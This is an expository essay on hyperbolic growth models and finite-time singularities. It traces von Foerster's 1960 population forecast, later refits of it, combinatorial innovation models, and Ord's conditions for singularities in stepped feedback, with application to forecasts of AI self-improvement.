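# Hyperbolic forecasts of AI capability: real finite-time singularities or artefacts of smoothing discrete progress?

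## What is a finite-time singularity, and what became of the best-known forecast of one?

A finite-time singularity is a date at which a growth model's value, or its rate of growth, becomes infinite. Models with such dates have a long history in demography and economics, and they have returned in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). Some equations that describe AI systems helping to build better AI systems give infinite capability at a finite date. Nobody will ever observe an infinite quantity, so a forecaster who gets such a date has to decide whether it signals a coming upheaval or is a by-product of how the model was written.

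The mathematics of a finite-time singularity takes only a few lines. The most famous forecast of one had world population reaching infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so we can learn from how the forecast turned out.

### Growth by doubling times

We can compare kinds of growth by how long each successive doubling takes. Under linear growth, a quantity that starts at 1 and gains 0.1 every year reaches 2 after 10 years, 4 after 30 and 8 after 70, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Under exponential growth, the quantity gains a fixed percentage of itself each year, like a savings account, and the doubling time stays the same. Under hyperbolic growth, that percentage rises as the quantity grows, and the doubling time shrinks to zero.

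One equation covers all of these:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is its rate of change, k sets the pace, and r, the returns parameter, determines how strongly the size of A feeds back into its growth. With r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. With r = 1, growth is proportional to size, and the solution is A = A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/k at any size, so A becomes enormous but is finite on every date.

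With r = 2, twice the size means four times the growth. To solve this case, divide both sides by A². The left side is then the rate at which 1/A falls, so 1/A falls at the constant rate k:

1/A = 1/A0 − kt

The straight line for 1/A slopes downwards and reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA0), where A is infinite. Solving for A gives the hyperbola A = 1/(k(t* − t)). The table compares the three cases for A0 = 1 and k = 0.1, so they all start with the same value and the same speed.

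| Year | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.375 | 1.94 | 2.55 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

The last column doubles after 5 years, then after 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into ten years. The philosopher Toby Ord does the same sum for computing in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If AI supplied the labour behind Moore's law, the steady improvement in computing speed, the ever-shorter doubling times would add up to four years.

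Other values of r above 1 behave in the same way, only less abruptly. The general date is t* = 1/((r − 1)·k·A0^(r−1)), and the curve has the form C/(t* − t)^q with q = 1/(r − 1), which is the definition of hyperbolic growth. With the numbers in the table, r = 1.5 moves the singularity from year 10 to year 20, and r = 1.1 moves it to year 100. As r approaches 1, the date moves later without limit. A forecaster who is unsure whether r is 1.1 or 1.5 is therefore unsure about the date by a factor of five, and if r could be 1, there may be no singularity at all.

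Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time passes 5 years at the 83rd doubling and 10 years at the 12,367th, and eventually exceeds any limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. It still eventually overtakes every exponential. Growth that does this is called super-exponential, whether or not it has a singularity.

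All of these equations treat growth as continuous, with a rate at each instant. Many processes move in steps, such as a bank adding interest once a year or an insect species producing one brood a season. A difference equation describes such a process by a rule that gives the next value from the present one. For the r = 2 case, with one step a year, the rule is next A = A + 0.1·A². Starting from 1, it gives 1.1, then 1.221, then 1.370. The smooth curve has 1.111, 1.25 and 1.429 on the same dates. It runs slightly ahead because each gain starts producing further gains immediately rather than at the next step. As the step shrinks towards zero, and the gain per step shrinks in proportion, the rule approaches the differential equation, which is called its continuous limit.

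### The population forecast of 1960

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. In November 1960 he and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the total levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that creatures able to communicate might behave differently. People can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition becomes, in game theory terms, a single player against nature. More people could then mean better protection against hazards and better living conditions, and hence faster growth per head, which would make r,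 as used above, greater than 1.

They wrote growth per head as some power of the population N and estimated the power from the data rather than fixing r in advance. They used 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding figures that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit made total growth proportional to N^2.01, which is r = 2 for practical purposes and gives the hyperbola N = C/(t* − t), with C at about 179 billion person-years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years.

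That decimal falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, called the exact day a joke and pointed to the margin of error, which is too wide to support a forecast of a particular day.

The three thought their extrapolation was modest because it went only 4% beyond the last observation. That is roughly true in years, but the mechanism works in doublings. The fitted curve doubles not quite five times between the year 1 and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years after that.

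They also claimed that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about 10 years. In each case the error is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining, so the forecast becomes more precise only as the date approaches, and it depends mostly on the latest observations.

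It is unclear how seriously they meant the forecast. The paper's subtitle made it conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Its closing pages proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population steady, which at 1960 rates meant cutting births by about half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, meant to show that projecting the past is hopeless in a system that can regulate itself, and to press people to act. The passing of the date therefore tests the fitted law rather than von Foerster's beliefs, and many people since have fitted such laws in earnest.

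### When growth left the curve

For some years the joke forecast was more accurate than the professional ones. As the predicted date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall published a reflection in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which covers Birchenall's piece, reports that conventional forecasts were repeatedly too low during the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola stayed close to the true totals until the late 1970s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two titles from *Science* that reflect the mood of the time: "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

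Accounts differ on when the curve failed. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the break in the 1990s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it came around 1993. Much of the disagreement disappears when growth rates and totals are considered separately. On the hyperbola, the yearly growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% in 1968, 3% in 1993 and 9% in 2016. David Roodman observed in an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. In the late 1960s, population was therefore growing faster than the formula predicted, and by 1974 it had reached 4 billion, when the formula gives 3.5 billion. Because of this lead, the true total stayed above the curve until 1993 or 1994, even though growth had been slowing for about two decades. In 2022, when population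 reached 8 billion, the formula gives around 40 billion.

The doubling times show the same pattern. According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the population reached 1 billion in 1805, 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022, so the doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years. The drop from 121 to 48 is even steeper than a hyperbola with r = 2 would produce. The next doubling should then have taken 24 years or less, but it took 48 again, as it would in exponential growth.

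TechSpot dates the weakening of the link between population size and growth rate to the mid-1960s, only a few years after the forecast appeared. The change did not become visible in the population totals until at least 25 years later. A good match between a hyperbola and the totals is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the feedback behind the curve is still operating.

A fall in births ended the feedback. Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, by Hart's figures, and yearly births per thousand people have dropped from 32 to 16. Von Foerster and his colleagues had asked for this halving, but it happened without a peoplo-stat, and neither famine nor lack of room forced it. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

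The idea that larger populations grow faster outlasted the forecast. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer showed that it could help to explain the broad course of population over roughly a million years. TechSpot reports that the association weakens when United Nations figures up to 2023 are added. These figures cover a small part of the timeline, but they strongly affect the result because they include the largest populations. The older figures fit the idea best, but they are estimates rather than counts, based on thin archaeological evidence and on assumptions about technology, land use and population density.

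The world held about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, going by the United Nations estimate cited in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

### Fitting the curve again

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examines whether population growth was ever hyperbolic, with sixty more years of data. His population figures run from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1/N against time, where N is the population, a simple test that earlier authors had mostly passed over. A hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling toward zero, so any departure from it is easy to see. He finds four phases.

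| Period | Kind of growth | Fitted numbers | Singularity if continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | exponential | grows 2.7-fold every 2,800 years | none |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 CE | super-exponential, becoming hyperbolic | feedback outweighs steady growth above 0.39 billion people | 3130 |
| 1700 to 2000 | hyperbolic | C = 263 billion person-years | 2030 |
| after 2000 | slowing | peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 | none |

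The equation dN/dt = N/T + N²/C covers the first two phases. Growth is exponential while N is small and the first term dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as N grows and the second term takes over. Around 1693 the constants changed and the speed of growth quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, another re-analysis from 2025, also finds that a hyperbola best describes the first 290 years of the industrial era.

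The two singularity dates in the table are hard to reconcile with the boast about Elizabeth I. If Yakovenko's second phase is right, a forecaster with good data in 1600 would have expected the singularity around 3130, missing von Foerster's date by eleven centuries rather than 110 years. Some of that gap may come from different reconstructions of early population. Still, the 1960 claim depended on one law having held for two thousand years, and Yakovenko's data show the law changing during that time.

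Recent data also do not determine the date precisely. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, obtained 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic indices. Yakovenko points out that they also tried fixing the year at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for the exponent q, all close to 1. Data up to the year 2000 could not distinguish between dates twenty years apart, because a slightly different exponent compensated for the change in date.

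Yakovenko's own forecast deserves some caution. Since population cannot be infinite, he replaces t* − t in the hyperbola with the square root of (t* − t)² + τ², where τ is a cut-off time that he fits at 32 years. The curve then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls as a mirror image of its rise. The data up to 2023 show the slowdown, but the peak and the symmetrical fall are built into the formula he chose. World population already exceeds 8.23 billion by the United Nations count, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

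Yakovenko expects a cut-off because of what he calls the growth time, the time a population would need to grow 2.7-fold if its percentage growth rate stayed where it is now. On a hyperbola, the growth time equals the time left until the singularity, so it is 30 years when 30 years remain. At some point it falls below a human lifetime, and Yakovenko argues that the smooth law has to fail there, much as the scaling laws of turbulence fail at the scale where viscosity dominates. The shortest growth time in his fit is 64 years, about the length of a life. The general argument is sound. By the end of 2025, Shendruk notes, the 1960 formula had the world's population doubling every six months, which no species with a nine-month pregnancy can sustain. But the argument is less convincing as an explanation of what happened. Growth rates peaked in 1968, when the formula's doubling time was still 29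 years, and they fell because families got smaller, not because people had reached a biological limit on how fast they could reproduce.

### The same curve in forecasts of AI

A month before von Foerster's date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) connected his hyperbola to current models of AI research, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. These models use the equation solved above, which has a singularity at a definite date when r is greater than 1. The modellers who proposed it take that date as the point where their model breaks down, and do not expect infinite progress.

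The population forecast failed because the feedback stopped, regardless of how the equation was written. The same could happen with AI if research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. Even if the feedback holds, the infinity in an AI forecast could come from the method rather than from AI progress itself. The equation might treat separate steps as a continuous flow, as a 2024 paper on macroevolution argues about the history of life. The forecast might also fit a smooth curve to hand-picked events, or use a measure of capability that goes to infinity while nothing else does.

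## How does the study of macroevolution explain apparent singularities?

The argument that continuous equations create false singularities comes from work on macroevolution, the largest-scale change in the history of life and society. In *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (*European Economic Review*, 2025), Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto try to explain why so many long historical series look hyperbolic. They argue that the hyperbolas appear because new things come from combining old ones, while the infinities at the end of the curves "arise from the continuous limit of inherently discrete models".

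Part of their evidence is milestone series, which are dated lists of major events. One goes back to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis. It has 27 entries, from the first stars of the Milky Way through the Cambrian explosion and the domestication of fire to the internet. Another, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. In both, the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

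To turn such a list into a growth rate, researchers divide one by the gap between neighbouring events, so a gap of 50 years becomes a rate of 0.02 milestones a year. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2022) fits a curve to this rate for the 27 events. The fitted rate is almost exactly 2.054 divided by the number of years left until 2029, and the curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation. A similar fit to Panov's list has its singularity in 2027.

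### Counting combinations

Bellina and colleagues took a mechanism for these curves from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman developed. The adjacent possible is everything that does not exist yet but is one step away from what does. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, give the example of the aeroplane, which combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. Each new thing can become a part of others, so the adjacent possible grows as people or nature explore it.

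The TAP equation turns this idea into a rule for counting:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)·M(t) + Σ A_i·(M(t) choose i)

M(t) is the number of things that exist at step t, whether molecules, species or tools. A fraction μ of them disappears at each step through extinction or obsolescence. "M choose i" is the number of groups of i things that can be picked from M, and A_i is the fraction of those groups that yield something new in one step. Σ adds up the results for all group sizes, from i = 1, where a single thing is modified, to i = M, where everything is combined at once. A_i usually falls as i rises, because large groups are harder to combine.

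Three things allow three single modifications, three pairs and one triple, which makes seven possibilities. Ten things allow 1,023 and twenty allow over a million. M things allow 2^M − 1, so each new thing slightly more than doubles the possibilities.

In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) calculated how the number of items grows if every combination succeeds, nothing goes extinct and no item is modified on its own. Starting from 2, the count goes to 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38, and the next number has more than 10^37 digits. These totals are inflated because the equation counts the same combinations again at every step. With that corrected, the sequence still grows extremely fast, going from 2 to 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10^17.

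Low success rates delay the explosion but don't make it less abrupt. If only 1% of combinations succeed at each step, the count takes about 80 steps to grow from 2 to 10, then passes ten billion a few steps later.

### From steps to a smooth curve

Each step adds a finite number of finite terms, so M stays finite after any number of steps, however fast it grows.

The infinity arrives when Bellina and colleagues take the continuous limit. They shorten the step to a length δ and multiply the extinction rate and all the coefficients by δ. The coefficients become A_i = δ·ν·α_i, where α_i is a pure number and ν is a rate per year that sets the timescale. Subtracting M from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives

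dM/dt = −σM + ν·Σ α_i·(M choose i)

with σ as the extinction rate per year.

The simplest case has no extinction and the same α for every group size. The sum is then very nearly α·2^M, so growth doubles with each new thing. Each wait for a new thing is then half as long as the last, like the doublings of the r = 2 hyperbola, and the singularity falls at

t* = t0 + 1/(να·ln 2·2^M0)

where M0 is the number of things at the starting date t0.

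This cascade cannot happen in the step-by-step rule, because a new thing cannot contribute to anything else until the next step. Letting δ go to zero removes this delay. According to Cortês and colleagues, the two versions stop agreeing once the doubling time becomes shorter than one step.

### Why the pace of milestones is hyperbolic but their number is not

To apply the equation to the milestone lists, Bellina and colleagues had to choose the coefficients α_i. They know of no specific mechanism that produces such events, so they allow every combination and give groups of i things the weight α^i, with α between 0 and 1. By the binomial theorem the sum is then (1 + α)^M − 1, and to a good approximation

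dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M = νe^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α)

Put simply, each milestone multiplies the pace of events by 1 + α. Call this pace ρ, so that ρ = dM/dt = νe^(βM). Differentiating once more gives

dρ/dt = β·νe^(βM)·dM/dt = βρ²

This is the r = 2 equation from the population forecast, applied to a rate instead of a quantity. The pace therefore follows the hyperbola ρ = (1/β)/(t* − t), with t* = t0 + 1/(βρ0), where ρ0 is the pace at t0. Korotayev fitted this curve, and the 2.054 in his formula corresponds to 1/β.

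The number of milestones follows a different curve:

M = (1/β)·ln(1/(e^(−βM0) − νβ(t − t0)))

Because of the logarithm, M rises very slowly. Each time the time left until t* shrinks to a tenth, milestones arrive ten times as fast, but M gains only 2.3/β, or about four milestones with the fitted values of β. M becomes infinite at t*, but nearly all of the increase comes at the very end. If the smooth curve for the longer list starts at 27 milestones in 2015, it reaches the hundredth less than a ten-millionth of a second before the singularity.

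To estimate β, Bellina and colleagues plotted 1/ρ against time, much as Yakovenko plotted 1/N, and fitted a straight line that passes through the most recent gap. They got 0.513 for the list of 27 events and 0.608 for the list of 20, so each milestone speeds up history by 67% on the first list and 84% on the second. They interpret α as the success rate of combinations, and take the similar values for the two lists as a sign that a similar process underlies both.

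The fit is weak evidence for combination, though, because any process in which each milestone multiplies the pace by a fixed factor would give the same curve. It is also hard to see how milestones such as the Milky Way, the domestication of fire and the invention of zero could combine to produce something new.

The smooth equation also gets the number of milestones wrong. With β = 0.513, it predicts that about 38 milestones would follow the first stars by 2015, but the list has 26. Bellina and colleagues warn that such errors arise when the gaps between events are long, and they use a stepwise version to reconstruct the count. For these lists, the smooth equation is therefore a rough approximation over all of history, not just near t*.

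### The five datasets

Bellina and colleagues fitted versions of the equation to five sets of data. The margins in the table are their statistical errors.

| Data | Continuous equation | Fitted singularity | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 milestones (Kurzweil and Modis) | dM/dt = νe^(βM) | 2058 ± 18 | 2029 |
| 20 milestones (Panov) | dM/dt = νe^(βM) | 2016 ± 3 | 2027 |
| World population, 1000 to 2020 | growth proportional to N² | 2084 ± 0.6 | 2026 |
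| World output, 700 to 2018 | growth proportional to K^1.5 | 2048 ± 0.4 | 2005, for output per head |
| US patents, 1800 to 2020 | dP/dC = e^(βC) | none | none |

The change in the fitted date from 2029 to 2058 is probably partly due to a dating error. Bellina and colleagues count the 27 events back from 2020, which puts the transistor, the structure of DNA and the onset of the Cold War in 1970. All three date from around 1950, so the original compilers probably counted back from 2000. Moving the recent events twenty years earlier would move the fitted date to about 2038.

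The singularity date fitted to Panov's list had already passed when the paper appeared. The last gap in that list runs from 1950 to 1990, and the three authors say the fitted date depends strongly on where a series ends. They regard this as a reason to distrust all such dates.

For population, Bellina and colleagues keep only the pairs (i = 2). N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to half of N², so growth is proportional to N² and the population follows a hyperbola. The population has to double before its growth quadruples, whereas in the milestone model a few extra events are enough, so the pace can rise sharply while the number of events barely changes. Bellina and colleagues criticise earlier work, including Korotayev's, for treating the two hyperbolas as products of one process, and the mathematics supports this criticism.

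Their reason for choosing pairs, that reproduction is an interaction between two people, is less convincing. People have children with one or a few partners, not with everyone alive, so doubling the population doubles the number of births rather than quadrupling it. The benefits of cooperation that von Foerster had in mind would explain the square better.

The narrow margin on the population date is also misleading, since in 1960 the same equation gave a date 57 years earlier. The new curve has to pass through the population of 2020, long after growth had left the old hyperbola. It implies an increase of about 120 million people a year, 60% more than the actual average of 75 million from 2020 to 2023, although Bellina and colleagues describe the two figures as consistent.

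They assume that growth in world output K is proportional to output times population, and observe that population has risen roughly as the square root of output. Growth is therefore proportional to K^1.5, so r is 1.5 and the curve has the form C/(t* − t)². Korotayev and Malkov (2012) had already reported, in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, that a very simple model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world output and population between the years 1 and 1973.

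Bellina and colleagues make a mistake when they check their output curve against recent growth. They calculate that output should have grown by about 3.6% in the year after 2018, close to the actual 3%, but they put the constant from the fitted hyperbola into the growth equation without doubling it, as the equation requires. The fitted hyperbola grows by 7.2% a year at that point, more than double the real rate. The date of 2048 does not depend on this mistake, but it comes from a curve that already failed to match economic growth.

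US patents behave differently from the other four series. The number of patents has grown exponentially, while the number of technological codes, the categories the US patent office uses to classify inventions, grew roughly linearly until 1980. Bellina and colleagues treat each patent as a combination of codes, so the number of patents depends on the number of codes. With 160,586 codes in 2020, their equation gives about 821 new patents for each new code.

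Patents thus grow exponentially with the number of codes and, as long as codes accumulate steadily, exponentially in time. Even the continuous version has no singularity, because patents in this model do not create new codes, and without that feedback they cannot grow fast enough to produce one.

### What the date of a singularity can tell us

Bellina and colleagues therefore conclude that a discrete model can diverge only as time goes to infinity. It has a value on every date, including t* and later, whereas the continuous solution does not exist beyond t*. To illustrate this, they extend the list of 27 events by two steps. The next gap is 30 years, which puts the 28th milestone in 2045, and the 29th falls around 2065, seven years after the smooth curve's singularity. They call the 2065 date purely speculative, and two steps are too few to show where a longer run would lead.

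Bellina and colleagues also reject two common readings of t*. Some researchers expect growth to slow before that date, since no real system can become infinite. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, for instance, notes that innovation in a field often accelerates, passes an inflection point and then slows, and asks whether technological society as a whole will do the same. Bellina and colleagues accept that scarce resources can slow growth, but object that the equations do not include resources, so the date at which they diverge is practically unrelated to any shortage.

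Other writers take t* as the date of a coming transformation. Kurzweil's technological singularity is the best-known example. Some scholars of Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one story, expect a "Threshold 9" instead. In *Explaining Technology*, Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023) wrote more cautiously that a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether". Bellina and colleagues answer that these forecasts extrapolate present growth without direct evidence that it will continue, and that the dates are too uncertain to use. They consider it a coincidence that the earlier estimate of 2005 for output per head fell close to the financial crisis of 2008.

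Much of this criticism would hold even if the models used continuous time. An equation that leaves out resources still could not predict when they will run out, and a wide margin of error would still be a problem.

The claim that the singularity is an artefact requires the discrete version to be the accurate one, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Bellina and colleagues justify the continuous limit by saying that time is continuous in most real situations, but later dismiss the singularity by saying that discrete models typically represent what real systems do. They also do not explain what a step would be in the history of life, or how long it would last.

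### The same equation, read the other way

Cortês and colleagues had noticed the same mathematical facts in 2022 but reached the opposite conclusion. They wrote that the absence of a true infinity could be considered "an artefact of the discretisation". This view is reasonable for a count that jumps from 127 to 10^38 in one step. No physical system could follow either version of the equation much further, so for many purposes it matters little that one stays finite.

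They were more concerned about the lack of warning. In one variant, single things give rise to new ones at 1% per step, while combinations succeed only one time in a million. The number of things then grows exponentially for about 200 steps and explodes when it reaches about 17. A forecaster in that world would see a clean exponential record and have no hint of the coming explosion.

An earlier version of the model, in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019), already used continuous time. Items appear one by one after random waits, which get shorter as the possible combinations multiply. Without extinction, the number of items becomes infinite at a finite time with probability 1. In the paper's main example, which starts from ten items, this takes 242 time units on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The singularity occurs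 even though the items are discrete. The original TAP equation has no singularity because its time step has a fixed length.

Later work does not always distinguish the two versions. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) applies the TAP equation to chemistry and describes the number of kinds of molecules as reaching infinity in a finite time, without mentioning steps.

Koppl and colleagues used a stepwise equation with groups of at most four goods to explain the Industrial Revolution as the late result of tinkering that had gone on for at least 200,000 years. They applied the equation only to the past, and thought that whether a technological singularity lay ahead was an important question and a difficult one to answer.

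### Forgetting old inventions

In all of these models, the oldest things can combine as readily as the newest unless they die out. Extinction does a poor job of slowing growth. In the example above with two initial things and a 1% success rate, Cortês and colleagues found that losing 0.4% of things per step delays the explosion from step 85 to step 167, while above 0.5% everything dies out. Only a finely tuned rate in between can delay both outcomes for long.

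A model that includes ageing works better. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) modelled each new invention as a combination of k earlier ones. They assumed that an invention becomes less likely to contribute to new ones as it ages, with age measured by the number of inventions made since.

Suppose first that an invention's usefulness falls as its age to the power −γ, with γ below 1, so old inventions become less useful but never entirely useless. Growth is then proportional to N^((1−γ)k), where N is the number of inventions, so the returns parameter r equals (1 − γ)k. A singularity requires k to be greater than 1/(1 − γ). If each invention combines two earlier ones (k = 2), a singularity still occurs when γ is below 0.5, and growth is exponential when γ is exactly 0.5.

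If usefulness instead falls exponentially with age, there is no singularity for any k. Only the most recent inventions contribute to new ones, about 500,000 of them in one of Solé and colleagues' examples. While the total is well below that number, nearly all inventions are still usable and growth looks hyperbolic. Later the usable stock stops growing, and new inventions arrive at a constant rate.

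Bellina and colleagues cite this work as a way to get exponential growth in patents, but with exponential ageing the late growth is linear, and Solé and colleagues did not intend to reproduce the patent record. Solé and colleagues also used differential equations throughout, so time in their model is continuous. The singularity still disappears, because inventors stop building on most of what exists.

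## When does counting in steps remove a singularity?

Bellina and colleagues hold that a model made of separate steps can become infinite only as time goes to infinity. That is true of the TAP equation but not of the random version by Steel and colleagues, which also adds its items one at a time and still reaches infinity at a finite date. The two differ in how long each gain takes. A quantity can become infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many gains fit into a finite time.

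For a smooth equation dA/dt = f(A), where f gives the speed of growth at each size, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If f is always positive, the model has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. This is an Osgood-type condition, which Ichida (2026) uses as the starting point for harder cases in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*. For dA/dt = 0.1·A² and A0 = 1, the integral is 10, so the singularity comes in year 10, as in the first table above. For f(A) = A·log(A), the integral is infinite, so the model has no singularity, although its solution overtakes every exponential.

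When growth comes in steps, a sum of waiting times replaces the integral. Whether the sum is finite depends on how the steps are timed.

### Steps of equal length

If every step takes a year, only finitely many steps come before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to a finite quantity, so the total is finite on every date. This proof, which Ord gives in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works however strongly growth feeds on itself, even if each step adds e^A. It also works for steps of unequal length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed positive minimum, because that minimum limits how many steps can fit before any date.

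Ord's everyday example is a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. We often don't hear steps that short, and a smooth equation is good enough for most purposes.

A smooth equation is a poor guide once the quantity changes a lot within one step. The rule next A = A + 0.1·A², with one step a year, starts out close to the hyperbola and then falls behind it:

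| Year | Smooth equation | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.29 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.13 |
| 12 | no value | 19.7 |
| 14 | no value | 398 |
| 15 | no value | 16,250 |
| 16 | no value | 26 million |

In year 17 the stepped version reaches 70 trillion, and from then on the number of digits roughly doubles every year. Counting in steps therefore removes the singularity but still leaves explosive growth, which comes about six years late. Anyone who had prepared for an upheaval in year 10 would have been right about nearly everything except the date.

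Shorter steps reduce the delay. With ten steps a year, each adding a tenth as much, the stepped version passes a million before year 11, though it still never becomes infinite.

The gap between the two columns is much larger than it would be under ordinary compounding. A savings account that pays 10% once a year grows 2.59-fold in ten years, and one that compounds the same rate continuously grows 2.72-fold. When growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, the same change in compounding raises the result from 6.13 to infinity. Ord concludes more generally that a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of compounding in a finite time.

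It would be a mistake to conclude that continuous time itself creates the singularity. In *Discrete vs. continuous dynamics in biology* (Jiao and Waxman, 2024), the two authors show that exactly solvable stepped systems have smooth equations that match them at every step, no matter how large the changes are. The example above illustrates this once A is large. The rule is then almost the same as next A = 0.1·A², so if we write x for A/10, each year squares x. The equation

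dx/dt = 0.693·x·ln(x)

passes through exactly the same values at the end of every year. It has the A·log(A) form, so its solution is smooth and finite on every date. The usual continuous limit gives a different equation because its feedback is immediate, and the singularity comes from that.

Doubling times can also be misleading. Between years 15 and 16, A grows by a factor of 1,626, which is nearly 11 doublings, or one every 34 days. Over the next year, it doubles every 17 days on average. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, as it does on a hyperbola, but there is no singularity because the feedback still arrives only once a year. Ord therefore distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one full round of feedback takes. Either large gains per round or short rounds can make the doubling time short, but only short rounds can lead to a singularity.

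### Steps that get shorter

Ord's main result covers rounds of any length. Let A_n be the value after n rounds and T_n the length of the nth round, with A constant until a round is complete. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives two conditions that are necessary and, together, sufficient for a singularity:

- the Zeno condition: T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … adds up to a finite time;
- the boundlessness condition: A_n eventually passes every finite level.

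The first is named after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches before finishing a race.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and the argument for equal steps applies. If A_n stays below some ceiling, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it higher. The remaining case is that the lengths add up to a finite total, t∞, and A_n has no ceiling. A_n then passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which end before t∞, so A grows without limit as t∞ approaches.

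Even if the length of each round shrinks towards zero, infinitely many rounds may not fit into a finite time. If the nth round lasts 1/n years, the total eventually exceeds any limit, as in the earlier example of doublings. If the nth round lasts 1/2^n years, the rounds last half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of one year. The borderline is close to 1/n, since rounds of 1/n^1.01 years already have a finite total of about 101 years.

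The size of the gains matters surprisingly little. Ord compares two loops:

- In one, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity.
- In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity.

Ord explains this in terms of slope, which is rise divided by run. A curve can get steeper because each step rises further or because each step takes less time, and a smooth equation doesn't distinguish between the two. In a stepped model, each rise is finite, so the slope can become infinite only if the time per step shrinks to zero.

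The theorem correctly sorts models by what happens after infinitely many rounds, though it can't be used to determine which of two models will produce more change in the next decade. Adding numbers to Ord's comparison shows this. If both loops start at A = 1 and the first round takes one year, the loop without a singularity goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, then passes 10^619 in the fourth round, after about two years. The loop with a singularity takes a billion rounds, or 19 years, to gain 21, and the remaining, infinite part of its growth happens in the 81 years after that.

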